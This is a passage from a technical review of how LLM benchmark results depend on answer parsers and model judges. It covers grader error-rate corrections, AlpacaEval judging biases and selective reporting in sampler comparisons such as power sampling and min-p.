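The split is approximate, because responses that used to be unreadable may be right more or less often than the others. The improvement is real for a user who needs an answer, but calling it better reasoning would be misleading. A paper can show the difference by reporting how many responses reached the length limit, how many had no readable answer, and how accurate the rest were. It can also regrade both methods' responses with a more lenient parser. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the checker's name, version and extraction settings, as well as the share of invalid responses.

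Power-SMC's results on GPQA show how much the parser can matter. Azizi and colleagues accepted only an exact letter and marked everything else wrong, even a response that described the correct option in words. Their scores for some of the models they share with Karan and Du are much lower:

| Model | Method | Karan and Du | Azizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 27.8 | 21.7 |
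| | Low temperature | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| | Metropolis–Hastings | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 27.8 | 23.2 |
| | Low temperature | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| | Metropolis–Hastings | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 27.3 | 21.2 |
| | Low temperature | 29.3 | 23.2 |
| | Metropolis–Hastings | 36.4 | 32.3 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling scored the same in both sets of results, but its gain over ordinary sampling was 4.0 points in the first and 10.1 in the second. For all four models tested, ordinary sampling scored below the 25% expected from guessing when graded with the strict parser, which suggests that the parser could not find an answer letter in many responses. Azizi and colleagues, who tested the models, attribute all the discrepancies to the parser, but with 198 questions, some could be due to chance.

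The parser also changes how the power samplers compare. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gap between Metropolis–Hastings and Power-SMC is half a point under the strict parser, whereas Karan and Du's 38.9% for Metropolis–Hastings is 5.6 points above Power-SMC's 33.3%. Scalable Power Sampling's 37.4% in the same comparison is identical to the figure Ji and colleagues published, so it probably came from a different parser.

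Some researchers exclude responses from the score when their parser can't extract an answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does this after carefully checking its parser, which extracted an answer from 98.7% of 500 responses, so the exclusion hardly matters there. It would matter a lot on AIME, where power sampling left almost twice as many of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses without an answer as standard sampling did. Excluding those responses would raise power sampling's score from about 11% to about 14%, and standard sampling's from about 10% to about 11%, rewarding power sampling for failing to finish more often.

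A poor parser can also hurt the baseline most. When Potamitis and colleagues improved the prompts and parsers for their ten reasoning strategies, every strategy's average score rose, but the simplest ones gained the most. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes an especially misleading case, in which the parser marks a baseline answer wrong even though its digits are correct, the new method asks the model to answer again, and the second answer happens to be in a format the parser can read. The study checked for this by testing whether its method made previously unreadable answers readable more often than the baseline did.

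### How grader errors change a gain

Let a be a method's true accuracy, t the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Then

observed accuracy = t a + f (1 − a)

If t and f are the same for both methods, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by t − f. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a true gain of 5 points appears as 4.25. Gupta and Joshi also give error rates for a model judge on MATH500, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Applying the formula to these rates and to those of the rule-based checker gives:

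| True accuracy | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| 55% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |

The judge would measure a 5-point gain as 2.5 points. It would also overstate the accuracy of any method whose true accuracy is below about 67% and understate it for any method above that.

As long as t is greater than f, equal error rates can't reverse a ranking, but unequal ones can. For two methods with the same true accuracy a, the apparent gain is

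a × (difference in t) + (1 − a) × (difference in f)

Suppose both methods are right half the time, but the new one's wrong answers are more persuasive, so f rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The new method then appears 5 points better. On a test like AIME, where a base model is wrong 90% of the time, the same change in f would add 9 points. A change in t matters more on easy tests. At 75% accuracy, better formatting that raises t from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 7.5 points.

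Differences in f can be much larger than this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. Sharpening may have a similar effect because it favors fluent text, but this would have to be measured. The risk is greater if a learned scorer has already selected the responses, because any wrong responses it selected are likely to be ones that a similar judge would also overrate.

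### Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

If people label a sample of responses, researchers can estimate t and f and solve the formula for the true accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − f) / (t − f)

The correction dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in t and f. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

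√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/m_w + a² t(1 − t)/m_c ] / (t − f)

where p is the observed accuracy on n test responses, and people have labelled m_w wrong and m_c correct responses. With a = 0.5, t = 0.95, f = 0.10 and 500 test responses, a perfect grader would give a standard error of 2.2 points. The imperfect grader gives 2.6 if its error rates are known exactly, and 3.4 if they come from 100 labelled responses of each kind.

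In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where t = 0.9, f = 0.3 and the true accuracy is close to zero, about 200 labels bring the width of the 95% interval below 10 points. By the same formula, a method with 50% accuracy would need about 640 labels to reach that width, even with unlimited test responses. The number falls somewhat if more of the labels go to whichever kind of response adds the most uncertainty.

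Comparing two methods is harder because each needs its own error rates. In the example with persuasive wrong answers, the observed scores are 52.5% and 57.5%. Correcting both with the first method's f of 0.10 gives 50% and 55.9%, which increases the false gain from 5 points to 5.9. Labeling 200 responses from each method, half of them correct, would remove the bias. But uncertainty from the labels alone would give the difference a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a true 5-point gain would be hard to establish.

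Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where using the same judge error rates for both models reversed the result of a comparison. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam for language models. On mathematics, the judges distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well for both models. On biology, one judge had a t − f of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so it accepted correct answers from Gemma barely more often than wrong ones. In one biology comparison, correcting with shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, with an interval, before relying on any corrected comparison.

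Human labels contain errors too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed mathematical proofs that human annotators had marked correct but a model judge had rejected. When the judge was GPT-5-mini or a stronger model, most of these proofs contained serious errors that the annotators had missed.

### AlpacaEval's judge and its fixed opponent

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-turbo judges each method's answers against answers it wrote itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists several biases of judge models, including a tendency to favor their own writing. This bias would lower every tested method's win rate, but by less for a method whose style is closer to GPT-4-turbo's.

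The length adjustment subtracts the estimated effect of response length from the log-odds of winning. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and 0.30 of that is due to longer responses by the fitted statistical model's estimate. Subtracting 0.30 leaves 0.11, or a win rate of 53%. The adjustment doesn't remove a preference for confident wording or neat headings, and it may penalize responses that are longer because they are more complete.

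Comparing methods against a fixed opponent can also give a misleading ranking if preferences are not transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. For example, a judge might rank the methods A, B, C on a third of prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. If C is the fixed opponent, B wins two-thirds of its comparisons and A wins one-third, so B looks better. But in a direct comparison, A beats B two-thirds of the time.

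These problems make small differences hard to interpret. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, Karan and Du's power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval, equivalent to about six of its 805 prompts.

The judge-based evidence for min-p, the sampler whose benchmark gains disappeared with equal tuning, had more basic problems. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, early versions of the min-p paper named neither the judge nor the models that wrote the responses, and gave no margins of error. The evaluation compared each sampler with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, though testing min-p directly against its rivals would have taken no more comparisons.

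The choice of which scores to report also favored min-p. Each of the two samplers had two scores available:

| Sampler | Win rate in the paper | Other available win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p | 52.01% | 50.14% |
| Top-p | 50.07% | 50.43% |

Comparing each method's better score would reduce min-p's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6. If the evaluation used all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the standard error of each win rate would be about 1.8 points, so even the published lead would be weak evidence that min-p is better.

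### How reliable model judges are

Simple agreement with human labels can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of responses are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the judge's improvement over chance agreement by the largest improvement possible, which gives this judge a score of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks, with 541,000 judgments, and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model. A judge's rank also changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that the judge will do well on another.

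The same study found that judges with very consistent verdicts often had a severe position bias. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent but useless. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias. Length bias was very small in all 21 models, although studies from 2023 had reported large effects. This is reassuring for newer evaluations, but AlpacaEval 2.0 still uses an older judge.

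How consistently a model judge repeats its own judgments depends on the task. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini sorted responses into five categories, and when it judged 200 responses a second time, it chose the same category for 96.5% of them. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The average scores it gave were steady enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models in the ranking. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that forcing a judge to pick a winner can make two nearly equal responses look more different than they are.

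A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The judges' verdicts also need parsing, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes parsing failures in its audit of judge reliability.

A model judge grading longer reasoning can be accurate on average but make large errors on individual solutions. *BenGER* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with blind human reviewers on solutions to German legal problems. The average scores differed by 0.01 points, but the judge was off by about 11 points on a typical solution. Its kappa with the reviewers on pass or fail was 0.60. In a separate test against a single expert's grades, the judge was an acceptable substitute on solutions written by people but not on those written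 by models. A judge tested only on human writing may therefore be unsuitable for comparing samplers.

### When a judge is good enough

Model judges do best when they have an answer key and only need to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o this task and compared 1,000 of its verdicts with human ones, finding a kappa of 0.93. Smaller judges are less dependable. Among answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model identified 59% of the correct ones, and 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A sensible approach is to accept the answers that pass the rule-based checker and send only the rest to a capable judge.

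For open-ended responses, a model judge can adequately detect large differences between methods if people have checked a sample from each method and the result holds whichever response the judge sees first. Detecting gaps of a point or two requires far more labelled responses than most papers collect. AIME doesn't need a judge because its answers are whole numbers, but a parser still has to extract them from the responses.
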